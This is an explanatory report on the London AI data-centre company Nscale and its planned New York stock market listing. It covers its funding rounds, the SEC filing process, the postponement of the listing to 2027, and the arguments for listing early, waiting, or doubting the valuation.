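# Nscale's planned stock market listing, from the hiring of banks in February 2026 to its postponement

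## What was reported in February 2026, and what Nscale is

Nscale, a London-based company founded in 2024, builds data centres, fills them with artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and rents out the computing power. By early 2026 its customers included Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its shareholders included Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips. It was also preparing an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on a stock exchange.

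Wang and Vinn (2026) reported for Reuters on 3 February, in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say*, that Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan for an initial public offering. They cited "people familiar with the matter", who wanted anonymity because the discussions were private and who said there was no timetable yet. Nscale and both banks declined to comment.

A bank in this role, called an underwriter, prepares the IPO, finds buyers and usually buys the shares from the company to resell them. Appointing underwriters shows that a company intends to be ready to list, but does not oblige it to do so. Wang and Vinn reported no offer size, share price or exchange. An outsider could not have looked up Nscale's finances that day either. The company's entry on the UK company register, Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*, dates the filing of its 2024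 accounts to 9 March 2026, five weeks later.

The sources' anonymity matters less because their claim was consistent with what was already public. Aker (2025), a Norwegian investment company and one of Nscale's largest shareholders, had told the stock market in September 2025 that it could convert its half of a joint venture into extra Nscale shares "at a future IPO". In October, as Wang and Vinn recalled, the Financial Times reported that Nscale planned to list in the second half of 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026), published on 8 January, the same two banks were already raising private money for the company, so they were natural choices for the IPO.

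Official records have since confirmed the report. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) cites files from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, showing that Nscale submitted a confidential draft of its listing document on 17 February, two weeks after the Reuters story. The public version from September lists both banks, alongside Morgan Stanley, as leaders of the sale. The listing date, which was uncertain in February, has since moved to 2027, most likely March, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026).

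### What a GPU data centre sells

The main chip in Nscale's business is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed it to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models requires the same kind of calculation, so developers use GPUs for that too. A large model needs thousands of them, connected so closely that they work almost as a single machine, along with cooling equipment and a large, steady supply of electricity. Few AI companies want to build all this themselves, so most pay a data centre operator to use its chips.

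Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which the industry calls hyperscalers, also rent out GPU computing, alongside hosting websites, databases and office software for customers of every size. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPU computing. Wang and Vinn class Nscale as a neocloud, along with the American company CoreWeave. CoreWeave went public in March 2025 at a value of about $23 billion, which had roughly doubled by early 2026. That rise in value helps explain why Nscale, a two-year-old company, would consider listing.

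Neoclouds compete with the hyperscalers but also depend on them for business. Microsoft, one of the three hyperscalers, rents from Nscale. Wang and Vinn attributed the rise of the neoclouds to demand for AI computing that exceeds what the hyperscalers can supply. Anyone who buys shares in a neocloud is therefore betting partly that this shortage will last.

Nscale prefers to call itself a "hyperscaler engineered for AI", though becoming a hyperscaler is still an ambition. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* that the company had 25,000 GPUs in service when it filed publicly in September 2026. Rijo gives its 2025 revenue as $33.0 million.

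Nscale's other favourite phrase, "vertically integrated", is more important to its case to investors. At the launch in 2024, the chief executive, Josh Payne, called the service "vertically integrated from the power connection to the cloud", in a statement that Digitalisation World ran as *Nscale launches its sustainable high-performance GPU cloud*. The chain starts with a site and its electricity, followed by a building with cooling and servers full of GPUs, connected by a fast network. Software then shares the GPUs out among jobs, and customers log into the resulting service or sign a contract for it. Many companies handle one or two of these links and buy in the rest. Nscale argues that a single owner can fit the links together, pass cheap power straight through to the customer, and avoid paying another company's margin at every stage. But a single owner also has to pay for every stage,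 mostly before any rent comes in, and Nscale has borrowed heavily to do so.

Nscale owns less of the chain today than the phrase suggests. Its first service ran from a building in Glomfjord, in northern Norway, that belonged to a sister company. By September 2025, Nscale (2025) was describing its services as running in "Nscale-owned and colocated data centres". Colocation means renting space for one's own equipment in a building that other companies also use. A year later, Deutscher counted five Nscale facilities in operation, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, four of them colocation sites. At those four, Nscale can own the chips and run the software, but a landlord controls the building and its power connection, the links that Payne put first.

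The integrated model thus mainly describes what Nscale is building. Its flagship campus in West Virginia is to run entirely on power from its own local grid. In summer 2026, the company agreed to buy the software firm Anyscale for about $1.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*.

### From bitcoin mining to Microsoft

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, an Australian bitcoin miner that started in 2021 with a small 5-megawatt site in Brisbane. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock to verify transactions and collect new coins as payment. Electricity is their main running cost, so they look for places where it is cheap. Data Center Dynamics' *GPU cloud firm Nscale launches offering access to AMD GPUs* reports that Arkon went on to acquire a hydropowered data centre in Norway and a large facility in Ohio, and raised $110 million in late 2023. Payne wrote on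 LinkedIn that part of that money would pay for an AI cloud service at the Norwegian site. A miner already has land with a working power connection, which is the slowest thing for an AI data centre to get, but it lacks GPUs, fast networks and customers who expect uninterrupted service.

According to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*, Payne had founded Arkon with Nathan Townsend, and the two spun Nscale out as a separate British company on 29 May 2024. Payne had earlier worked in coal mining. He had also set up a SPAC, a shell company that raises money on a stock exchange to merge with a private business and so take it public.

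He has tried to take a company public before. In February 2024 Arkon set out to list on the Amsterdam exchange by merging with a shell company called BM3EAC, but the two sides called off the merger that November. Preparations for a listing therefore don't always lead to one. Rijo found that a reorganisation in May 2026 placed Arkon and Nscale's operating company under one new parent. The public would buy shares in that parent.

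The company changed direction quickly after the spin-out. It launched as a showcase for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and promised cheap, renewable computing to start-ups and universities as well as large firms. Within eighteen months its business rested on Nvidia's chips and a few very large customers. These were the main projects it had announced by the time of the Reuters report:

- For Microsoft, Nscale said in October 2025 that it would deploy around 200,000 Nvidia chips across Europe and the United States. The two were also planning a supercomputer at Loughton, in Essex, and a data centre at Narvik, in Norway.
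- For OpenAI, Nscale and Aker were building Stargate Norway, a $1 billion partnership with a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Nvidia were also partners in a British counterpart, Stargate UK.

All of this work was still to be done. The Microsoft figure alone is eight times the 25,000 GPUs that Nscale had running in September 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became a customer only in August 2026, with agreements worth up to $44.6 billion.

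The British government also supported Nscale, calling it "one of our leading home-grown success stories" in a January 2025 press release, when the company was less than eight months old. Computer Weekly was sceptical, with reason, because four of the seven directors lived in the United States, most of the working equipment was in Norway, and the parent business was Australian. Nscale is registered and headquartered in Britain. The British label has had some commercial use, since the company pitches itself to European governments that want AI computing on their own soil. But investors can learn little from it about where the revenue will come from, and the largest building plans are in the United States.

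### The money raised up to March 2026

Young companies sell new shares privately in rounds, which they label by letter. Computer Weekly lists a seed round of $30 million in December 2023, before Nscale legally existed, and a Series A of $155 million a year later, both much smaller than the rounds that followed.

On 25 September 2025 Nscale announced a Series B of $1.1 billion and called it the largest in European history. Aker led the round, and other investors included Nvidia, Dell, Nokia, Fidelity and the hedge fund Point72. According to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025), Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake. This implies a valuation of about $3.06 billion ($285 million divided by 0.093), close to the figure of around $3.1 billion that Wang and Vinn reported.

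Six days later, Nscale (2025) announced another $433 million in a "Pre-Series C SAFE" from backers including Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and the asset manager Blue Owl. In a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, the investor provides capital now in exchange for shares at a later date, according to Tech.eu's *Nscale closes $433M round, days after bagging $1.1BN funding* (2025). The next full funding round usually sets the number of shares, so the company and the investor don't need to agree on a valuation at the time of the investment.

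The next full round was the Series C, which Nscale (2026) announced on 9 March 2026. Aker and the American investment firm 8090 Industries led the round, which raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion. The $2 billion includes the money raised in October; Nscale described the raise as "inclusive of the Pre-Series C SAFE". The new money in March was therefore about $1.57 billion. The three announcements together come to $3.1 billion, not $3.53 billion, which would count the October money twice. With the seed round and the Series A, the total is a little under $3.3 billion.

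Nscale's valuation rose from $3.1 billion to $14.6 billion in less than six months, to 4.7 times its earlier level. Nscale did not specify whether the higher figure includes the $2 billion of new money. If it does, that money explains some of the increase, but the remainder is still about four times the September valuation. Between the two valuations, Nscale had announced the 200,000-chip order from Microsoft and agreed to absorb the Norwegian joint venture, including the half that Aker owned. Neither had yet produced much revenue, so the investors were paying for contracts and for the company's chances of fulfilling them.

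Among those investors, Nvidia makes the GPUs that Nscale installs, Dell supplies computing equipment, and Nokia announced a networking partnership on the day it invested. A supplier can afford to pay a generous price for shares in a company that will spend much of the money on the supplier's own products, so the $14.6 billion figure calls for some caution as a guide to what the public would pay. It shouldn't be dismissed, though, because Citadel, Jane Street and Point72 bought into the same round, and they are trading and investment firms that don't sell computing equipment. Rijo notes that the company plans a class of non-voting shares, which Nvidia alone will hold after a listing.

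Nscale announced three new directors with its Series C: Sheryl Sandberg, former chief operating officer of Meta; Nick Clegg, former British deputy prime minister and later Meta's president of global affairs; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo who sits on the boards of Costco and Berkshire Hathaway. Companies House dates all three appointments to 25 February, eight days after the confidential filing in the United States. Three other directors left the same day, including Jing Yin, who had joined only in October. Townsend, Payne's partner from Arkon, had also left in October. The Next Web remarked that the board "now reads like a listing prospectus". That is about right, because the new directors know listed companies, regulators and politicians very well but have spent much less of their careers on power and construction.

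## How a New York listing works, and how far Nscale has got

A company going public in the United States first hires banks, which help it draft a prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the draft, and the company then files it publicly and amends it until it is complete. Next, the company sets a price range, meets investors and sets a final price. Trading usually begins the next morning. Nscale had hired banks by February 2026 and filed publicly in September. In early December it was still amending the prospectus and had not set a price range.

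### Choosing the banks

A company usually invites several banks to compete for the work. Each bank estimates how much the shares would sell for and which investors it could bring in. The winners become the lead banks, which advise on how many shares to sell and when, check the company's claims, help write the prospectus and run the investor meetings. They also keep the "book", a list of who has ordered how many shares and at what price. The banks' early valuations are not binding, and a bank has a reason to estimate high because it wants the job.

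Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were already running Nscale's private fundraising by 8 January, Bloomberg reported. It closed on 9 March, five weeks after Reuters reported that Nscale had hired them for the IPO, so the two banks were preparing the public sale while still sounding out private investors. This saved time because they had already seen the contracts and accounts. It also made their task awkward, since investors who had just bought in at a $14.6 billion valuation would expect the public to pay more.

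Morgan Stanley was named later than the other two lead banks. On 21 August Bloomberg was still naming only the original two, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026). Four weeks later the public filing listed three lead banks and many others, 23 underwriters in all according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026). That article treats the strength of the lead group as a sign that Nscale expects solid demand from big investors. That may be right, but companies also give smaller underwriting roles to banks that have lent to them or might do so, and Nscale needs lenders, so the number of underwriters is weak evidence of demand for the shares.

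Once a company starts preparing an IPO, American law limits what it can say in public. Remarks that stir up interest in the shares before the filing can count as an illegal offer, so companies tend to keep quiet. Nscale's refusal to comment in February was therefore routine. For the same reason, most of what is known about the timetable comes from unnamed people talking to reporters.

### The draft and the SEC's review

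The central document is Form S-1, the registration statement that a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its main contracts and shareholders, and how the company plans to use the money it raises, and includes audited accounts. The company's lawyers write much of it. The lead banks check it closely because investors who lose money on a misleading S-1 can also sue them as underwriters, and they would then have to show that they investigated with reasonable care. So the banks question managers, read contracts, speak to customers and ask the auditors for a letter supporting the figures.

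Nscale confidentially submitted its first draft on 17 February. A confidential review lets a company answer the SEC's questions, or abandon the listing, before its competitors and customers can read its accounts. The SEC's staff usually send their first comments after about four weeks. The company replies with a revised draft, and the process repeats until the staff have no more comments. They check whether the disclosure is complete and clear, not whether the shares are a good investment, so an S-1 that has completed the review carries no endorsement of the business.

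Seven months passed between Nscale's first draft and its public filing. The SEC publishes its comment letters only after a review is over, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of that time its questions took up. A prospectus drafted in the spring would also have needed a good deal of rewriting, because during those months Nscale closed its Series C round, moved under a new parent company, agreed to buy Anyscale and signed up Anthropic. Nscale was putting its contract total at $51 billion on 7 August (Dina, 2026, *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog*), and by 4 September it was telling investors $103 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*).

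### The public filing of 18 September

Dina wrote on 7 August that Nscale was preparing a US listing for as soon as September. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported a target of $3 billion, with the same timing. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* noted that this would be about twice the $1.5 billion that CoreWeave raised in its listing. PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) gave $3 billion as the maximum and September as the earliest month, which left room for a smaller or later sale.

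On 18 September Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1. It plans to list ordinary shares on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL, but has not yet given the number of shares or the price range, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York*. Companies normally leave these figures out of their first public filing and add them once their banks have a better idea of demand.

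By then a September listing was no longer possible. A company that files its S-1 confidentially must make it public at least 15 days before starting formal investor meetings. Fifteen days from 18 September is 3 October, and the meetings usually take a week or two, so the earliest realistic date for a first trade was around the middle of October.

Nscale does not appear to have explained publicly why it chose New York over London, so its reasons can only be inferred. The closest comparisons, CoreWeave and the Dutch neocloud Nebius, both trade on Nasdaq in New York, and the investors and analysts who follow them would need less persuading that a company of this type can be worth tens of billions. Nscale's largest planned campus is in West Virginia, and several of its directors live in the United States. These facts do not rule out London, but they suggest that the British identity Nscale has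 used with governments had little influence on where it wanted to raise money.

### The amendment of 12 November

The company files amendments to fill in the blanks and keep the document accurate. If it signs or loses a large contract, or runs short of cash, between the first filing and the sale, it must disclose that in the prospectus before investors buy.

Nscale amended the filing on 12 November without setting a valuation, although 24/7 Wall St. had told readers in September to watch for the next amendment as the place "where the valuation gets set". EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reported that the price range and share count were still blank eight weeks after the public filing.

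The company did add newer financial information, some of it unwelcome. It estimated its net loss for the nine months to 30 September at $1.69 billion, on revenue 14.4 times that of the same period in 2025. It also told investors, "We will require additional capital to fund our business" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). According to Eastmoney, Nscale had previously said that its existing resources would last at least twelve months. A company can't easily launch a sale in the same week that it withdraws such an assurance, because investors will want time to work out what has changed.

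### From the price range to the first trade

Nscale has not publicly started the remaining steps. The next step would be an amendment giving a price range, for instance $18 to $20 a share, and the number of shares for sale. Multiplying the price by all the shares that will exist after the sale gives the company's implied value. The range is the company's first public statement of what it thinks it is worth, and cutting it later would be embarrassing.

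The roadshow follows, in which the chief executive and finance chief spend a week or two presenting to fund managers, in person and online. Meanwhile, the banks record how many shares each fund wants and the most it would pay. If orders far exceed the shares on offer, the company can raise the price range. If they fall short, it can lower the price, sell fewer shares or stop the listing. CoreWeave offered its shares at $47 to $55 in March 2025, found too few buyers, and sold fewer than planned at $40.

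The SEC lets companies meet privately with large institutional investors before the roadshow, whether or not they have filed publicly, a practice known as testing the waters. The meetings are not binding, but they can show a company early on that its hopes are too high. Something similar seems to have happened to Nscale, since Eastmoney relays that investors had suggested a valuation range well below management's before the company published one.

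On the evening before trading, the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company and the lead banks agree the final price, and they sign the underwriting agreement. The banks are not committed to buying the shares until they sign, and either side can withdraw before then, in some cases after more than a year of work. The banks allot the shares to investors overnight, and the exchange opens trading the next day once it has matched the first buy and sell orders. The company gets its money when the sale settles, a day or two later.

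The banks earn their fee from the same transaction, by buying the shares from the company at a discount and selling them at the public price. The difference is called the spread. If investors pay $20 a share and the spread is 3%, the banks pay the company $19.40 and keep 60 cents. Spreads in mid-sized American IPOs have long clustered around 7%, while very large companies negotiate much lower ones. On a $3 billion sale, each percentage point is worth $30 million. By custom, about a fifth of the spread pays for managing the deal, another fifth pays for the underwriting risk, and the rest goes to whoever sells the shares, so most of the 23 banks can expect a small share. The prospectus has to disclose the spread, but Nscale can't give a dollar figure while the price is blank.

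Underwriters also usually get an option to buy up to 15% more shares at the same price within 30 days. On $3 billion of stock, that would be another $450 million. The underwriters first sell these extra shares without owning them. If the price then falls, they buy the shares they owe in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option and the company raises more money. Existing shareholders normally promise not to sell for about 180 days.

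The banks earn the spread only if the sale is completed, so a postponement leaves them unpaid for most of their work so far and gives them a reason to want the deal done. But they will have to sell other companies' shares to the same funds next year, which makes them wary of pushing through a price that will soon collapse.

### The postponement

The first sign of a delay came on 10 November, two days before the amendment, when the Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were assessing whether to pause the listing until the following year. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) repeated the report but said the agency could not immediately verify it. The amendment did not contradict the report, since a company considering a delay still has good reason to keep its filing current so that any later sale is not slowed.

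On 3 December Bloomberg reported that the listing had slipped to 2027. According to Eastmoney's account, people familiar with the matter said Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, but that the date could still change and might be earlier. Nscale has not announced the new window. The previous one, "as soon as September", came from the same kind of source.

The main reason in that account is that investors lost some confidence in the AI building boom after Nscale filed. CoreWeave and Nebius both fell sharply in November and remained far below their earlier highs. Fund managers judge a newcomer against the companies they can already buy, so if CoreWeave gets cheaper, Nscale has to as well. The gap between what management hoped for and what investors suggested probably reflects the same problem. But executives were already weighing a pause by 10 November, so any further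 falls later in the month can only have confirmed their doubts.

A shorter item on the same Chinese site, 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), adds that data centre projects in Britain and Norway had run into building obstacles. It is a second-hand summary and deserves less weight, but it fits what was already known. Microsoft had pulled out of a British project in October, and *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) had immediately linked that withdrawal to the listing. A falling market would have hurt any neocloud, but trouble at Nscale's own sites is specific to the company, and a market recovery by March would not fix it.

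Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete, according to the people whose account Eastmoney relays. They also said that a listing would raise money from the shares and open up more kinds of borrowing, so the delay postpones both.

Nscale can wait without withdrawing its S-1. The SEC may treat a registration statement as abandoned if it has been on file for nine months without taking effect, which for Nscale would be in mid-June 2027. A March listing would fall well within that limit, but the age of the accounts is a tighter constraint.

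### How old the accounts may be

The SEC limits the age of the accounts in a prospectus so that investors do not have to buy on outdated figures. Under Rule 3-12 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rulebook for financial statements, the latest balance sheet of a company new to the market must be less than 135 days old on the day the registration takes effect. If it is older, the company must add more recent interim accounts, which need not be audited.

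For the first 45 days of a new financial year, a company can still use its third-quarter accounts if the audited accounts for the year just ended aren't ready. After that, it needs the audited accounts. The rule allows extra time only to companies that already file reports with the SEC, expect a profit for the year, and made one in at least one of the two years before. Nscale doesn't yet file these reports and is losing money heavily, so it gets no extension.

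Nscale's financial year follows the calendar year. Counting from the rule's long-standing text gives these dates:

| Latest accounts in the prospectus | Last day the registration can take effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026, interim | 11 November 2026 | 134 days after the balance sheet |
| 30 September 2026, interim | 14 February 2027 | 45 days after the year end |
| 31 December 2026, audited | 14 May 2027 | 134 days after the balance sheet |

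The first date is a public holiday, and the second is a Sunday followed by another holiday. The usual practice of moving to the next working day would make them 12 November and 16 February.

The June accounts therefore expired on the day Nscale amended its filing. The September figures in that amendment were estimates, which do not count as interim accounts. Two days later, Rijo was still using the headline loss from the six months to June. To list in December, Nscale would have had to file full third-quarter accounts, set a price range, hold a roadshow and price the shares before the market slowed for Christmas. That was feasible only for a company that had already found buyers for its shares.

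A listing in January or the first half of February could use the September accounts, once Nscale has filed them in full. A March listing would need audited accounts for 2026. This lends some support to the suggestion that the date might be brought forward, since an earlier listing would not have to wait for the auditors.

It is unclear whether Nscale is a foreign private issuer, a category of overseas company to which the SEC gives more time. The category excludes companies with mostly American shareholders and strong business ties to the United States. Foreign private issuers normally file on Form F-1. Nscale's use of Form S-1, the domestic form, suggests that it is following the domestic timetable, though a foreign company may choose that form voluntarily.

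CoreWeave's listing shows that March is feasible under the domestic rules. The company filed publicly on 3 March 2025 with audited accounts for 2024, and its shares began trading on 28 March. To match that, Nscale's auditors would have to finish about nine weeks after the year end, in a year when the company changed its parent, took on billions of dollars of debt and agreed a large acquisition. Its British holding company filed its 2024 accounts more than fourteen months after that year ended. The next audit should go faster, because a private company has little reason to hurry and Nscale has since been through months of SEC review, but it will have to go much faster for the shares to trade by the end of March.

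## Three views of whether Nscale is ready to go public

People who follow Nscale disagree about whether the business will be ready for public shareholders, even if the auditors finish in time for March. For most of 2026 the company and its backers wanted to list early and at a high price. By November its executives were considering whether to wait. Many journalists and analysts doubt that the price is justified, whenever Nscale lists, because it depends on data centres that the company has yet to build.

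### The case for listing early at a high price

Nscale argues first that AI computing is so scarce that developers sign contracts years ahead. When Nscale announced its Series C in March, Payne called the result "the largest infrastructure buildout in human history". The technology news site The Information criticised the company that month in *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers* (2026), but it also described demand as "off the charts" and pointed to Meta's new agreement to spend up to $27 billion renting computing from Nebius.

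Meeting that demand takes electricity, and both grid connections and large gas turbines can take years to get. In West Virginia, Nscale plans to avoid both waits by drawing gas from two nearby pipelines and burning it in roughly 1,000 small Caterpillar generators, linked to work as one power plant. Stu Pann, a senior adviser to the company, told The Information that the generators are "small and fast to deploy". State politicians have also helped by passing a 2025 law that puts giant data centres in special districts under state control, which effectively blocks local objections. If power is the scarce input, a company that controls a site like this can offer customers something they can't easily find elsewhere. The argument is weaker in Britain, where Nscale has to wait for a connection to the national grid like everyone else.

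Customers have also signed contracts that now total more than $100 billion, much of it from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Nscale says it has the people to deliver. Nidhi Chappell, its president of AI infrastructure, who used to run AI infrastructure at Microsoft, said of the West Virginia project, "We have the experience and the recipe to scale." Sandberg has compared the company and Payne to early Facebook. According to The Next Web, Nscale argues that it deserves a higher price than other neoclouds because it is vertically integrated.

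Finally, the higher Nscale's share price, the less of the company it gives up for each dollar it raises. To raise $3 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, including the new money, it would sell less than 9% of itself. At its Series C valuation of $14.6 billion, it would have to sell more than 20%. Koopman (2026), in *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing*, cites a source close to the company who said that New York offers a deeper pool of capital and more investors who understand AI infrastructure. Selling shares should also make borrowing easier, because shareholders take losses before lenders do.

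Each of these points supports listing at some stage, but the reason to list soon is that investors may not stay willing to buy. The news site Forkast observed that data centre companies are trying to reach public investors before the AI labs they serve do. The Information warned that once one heavily indebted neocloud fails, "investors will flee the rest". It was criticising the whole group, but the warning also gives each company a good reason to raise money before that happens.

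Nscale has fallen far behind a revenue forecast it used to pitch investors. In March documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for the Series C, Nscale expected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming that it completed its purchase of the West Virginia site. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $307.5 million, by its own preliminary estimate. To reach the 2026 forecast, it would need about seven times as much revenue in the fourth quarter as in the third. The company may only be late, but investors who saw the March documents have reason to be more skeptical of its next forecasts.

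### Who gains from an early listing

The people making this case stand to gain from a listing. Payne has a share award worth $350 million that vests in stages until 2032, according to Young's *Nscale founder Josh Payne in line for $350m payout after US float* (2026). The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026), a round-up of press comment, reports that Clegg holds more than 900,000 shares. The banks' fees also depend on the shares being sold.

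8090 Industries, which co-led the Series C, was on both sides of Nscale's agreement to buy American Intelligence & Power, the owner of the West Virginia site. A merger between 8090 and the site's developer had created that company only seven weeks before The Information wrote about the agreement. 8090 was also telling prospective investors that Nscale could go public by September. Its enthusiasm can't count as an independent opinion of the site, though the site may still be a good one.

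Nvidia supplies Nscale's chips, so it gains if the company raises money by any route. In the pre-IPO round in September, it and the hedge fund Third Point also agreed to buy convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Forkast reported that the Third Point-led notes would convert at a double-digit discount to the IPO price, with the valuation capped at $30 billion.

If the discount is 15%, every $100 lent becomes about $118 of shares at the listing price, whether Nscale lists at $15 billion or $30 billion. Above about $35 billion, the cap applies instead, and the gain rises with the valuation. The noteholders therefore need a listing much more than a high price, and their willingness to invest is weak evidence that Nscale is worth $35 billion.

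### The case for waiting

Nscale's backers have argued for a listing more loudly than anyone has publicly argued for a delay, but a delay was always an option. When The Information reported in the summer that Nscale was about to hold an investor day in New York, in what it called a jittery market, it added that the company "could still choose to delay". The main known supporters of a delay are the executives who were considering a pause in November. Existing shareholders could also have an interest in waiting, since selling new shares at a low price would shrink their stakes while raising little money.

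The argument starts from the premise that a company that can still raise a great deal privately does not have to accept whatever price the stock market offers in a bad month. Nscale closed its pre-IPO round at $3.36 billion a week after filing publicly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). That was slightly short of the $3.5 billion it wanted, and $1 billion from Nvidia was still to come, but the round was larger than the $3 billion Nscale reportedly hoped to raise from the public.

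Waiting should also raise Nscale's valuation. Investors pay less for a contract when they doubt that the seller can deliver, and each site that starts running removes some of that doubt. At a valuation of $17.5 billion, around the middle of the range that investors reportedly suggested, Nscale would have to sell about 17% of the company to raise $3 billion, compared with 10% at $30 billion. On those figures, a year spent getting sites running could let existing shareholders keep about seven percentage points more of the company.

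Money also can't remove every delay, as Data Centre Review pointed out about the planned site at Loughton, which has been waiting for a grid connection. Cash from an IPO would not bring the connection forward, so listing early at a low price would gain Nscale little there.

The reasoning is sound for a company that can wait, but it is less clear that Nscale can. To build the West Virginia campus for Anthropic, it must raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity, about nine times the size of the September round. According to Eastmoney's account of the filing, Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to secure financing or bring the project into service on time. Unlike at Loughton, a shortage of money could cause a delay here. Nscale also withdrew its twelve-month funding assurance in November, which further weakens the case for waiting.

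The private funding was partly tied to the listing. Investors bought notes whose terms referred to an IPO price, so they presumably expected an IPO. Private investors may be less generous once the listing starts to slip. Outsiders can't tell whether Nscale is waiting for a better price or because too few investors will pay the current one, and reports of the postponement contain some support for both explanations.

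### The sceptics' case

The sceptics object to paying now for things Nscale has yet to build, though they mostly accept that it has grown quickly and that its customers want what it sells. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch*, from September, called the company "a puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race", but acknowledged that its growth and contracts looked promising "at first blush". The site had already named Nscale the "riskiest AI firm" in March, ahead of CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank. It estimated that each gigawatt of Nvidia-powered servers costs more than $50 billion to set up. Nscale's plan for roughly 8 gigawatts in West Virginia would therefore need hundreds of billions, not including the cost of power.

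A $35 billion valuation depends on Nscale finding this money, building the sites and keeping them busy. If any of these goes wrong, the contracts will bring in much less than their total. The Week cites FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets blog, which said the valuation looked heroic for a company worth $14.6 billion six months earlier and called the listing a bet "that investor enthusiasm for computing infrastructure projects will endure". Olivier Darmouni, an associate professor at HEC Paris, warned in Fortune that AI infrastructure companies are building faster than they are generating revenue, which makes the business model a high-risk bet even while demand is strong. HEC Paris's *Nscale has raised billions to power Europe’s AI ambitions* summarises his comments.

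Relying on a few customers makes the bet riskier, and Anthropic alone now accounts for about 42% of Nscale's contract total. Todorova (2026), in *Nscale IPO*, the most detailed of the sceptical analyses, recalls that Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in September 2025 and that OpenAI paused it seven months later, citing energy costs and uncertain regulation. Nscale had little control over either. When Microsoft pulled out of Loughton in October 2026, Nscale told the Telegraph that the relationship remained "strong and long-term" and that its other Microsoft contracts were unaffected, according to Wheatley. Even if that is true, a supplier with hundreds of customers probably wouldn't have needed to give such an assurance.

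Todorova also worries that the hyperscalers will build their own capacity quickly enough to leave Nscale with expensive chips that too few customers want to rent. Those chips are security for Nscale's loans, and lenders have generally assumed that they will stay useful for five or six years. If the chips lost value faster than that, the loans would be backed by less collateral just as Nscale's rental income was falling.

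The sceptics' remaining objection is to Nvidia's double role as supplier and investor. Nvidia committed $2 billion to the September notes, twice what Nscale first disclosed, as Dina noted in November. Dina also relayed a report by The Information that deals at Nscale depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at its recent pace. Yet Nscale told investors that Nvidia has no obligation to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". If Nvidia invested less, Nscale could lose a source of money and much of its appeal to other investors, while still having to buy Nvidia's chips.

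Most of these critics have no obvious stake in the share price, though dramatic warnings attract readers. Todorova writes for Leverage Shares, which sells funds that multiply the gains and losses of other investments. It benefits from heavy trading whether prices rise or fall, so it has no clear reason to talk Nscale down. The fund managers who suggested a lower valuation would be buying the shares, so their range is partly a negotiating position as well as an opinion about the company.

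In an article on 31 August, Todorova judged that a valuation of $14.6 billion "leaves little room for major execution problems". Management later hoped for more than twice that valuation.

### Where the views part

The three views agree that demand for AI computing is strong today, that Nscale needs far more money than it has, and that most of what it has promised is not yet running. They differ on how likely the company is to raise the money and deliver what it has promised, and on what a share is worth in the meantime.

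Nscale's backers and the sceptics disagree about the value of its contracts. The backers treat the total as revenue the company will receive. The sceptics want to know how much a customer would still owe if a site opened a year late, and what would happen if Anthropic left.

The dispute over money is about whether Nscale can raise at least $30 billion for a single campus, and whether it can do so without a listing. Supporters of an early IPO believe that public shares would bring in more lenders. Those who favour waiting are relying on private investors to cover the shortfall until Nscale lists. The sceptics doubt that Nscale can count on either the extra lenders or the private investors.

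Nscale expects to deliver up to 2 gigawatts in West Virginia by the first half of 2028. Its supporters believe that generating power on site removes the usual cause of delay. Sceptics expect more delays because a Guardian journalist found in March 2026 that construction had not started in Loughton, on a site due to house more than 23,000 Nvidia chips by early 2027.

The disagreement over price depends on the other three, but it also affects them. If investors value Nscale at $30 billion or more, it can raise money on better terms, which makes the sites and therefore the contracts more likely to succeed. At $16 billion to $19 billion, raising the same amount would dilute existing shareholders much more, and the company may decide to raise less.

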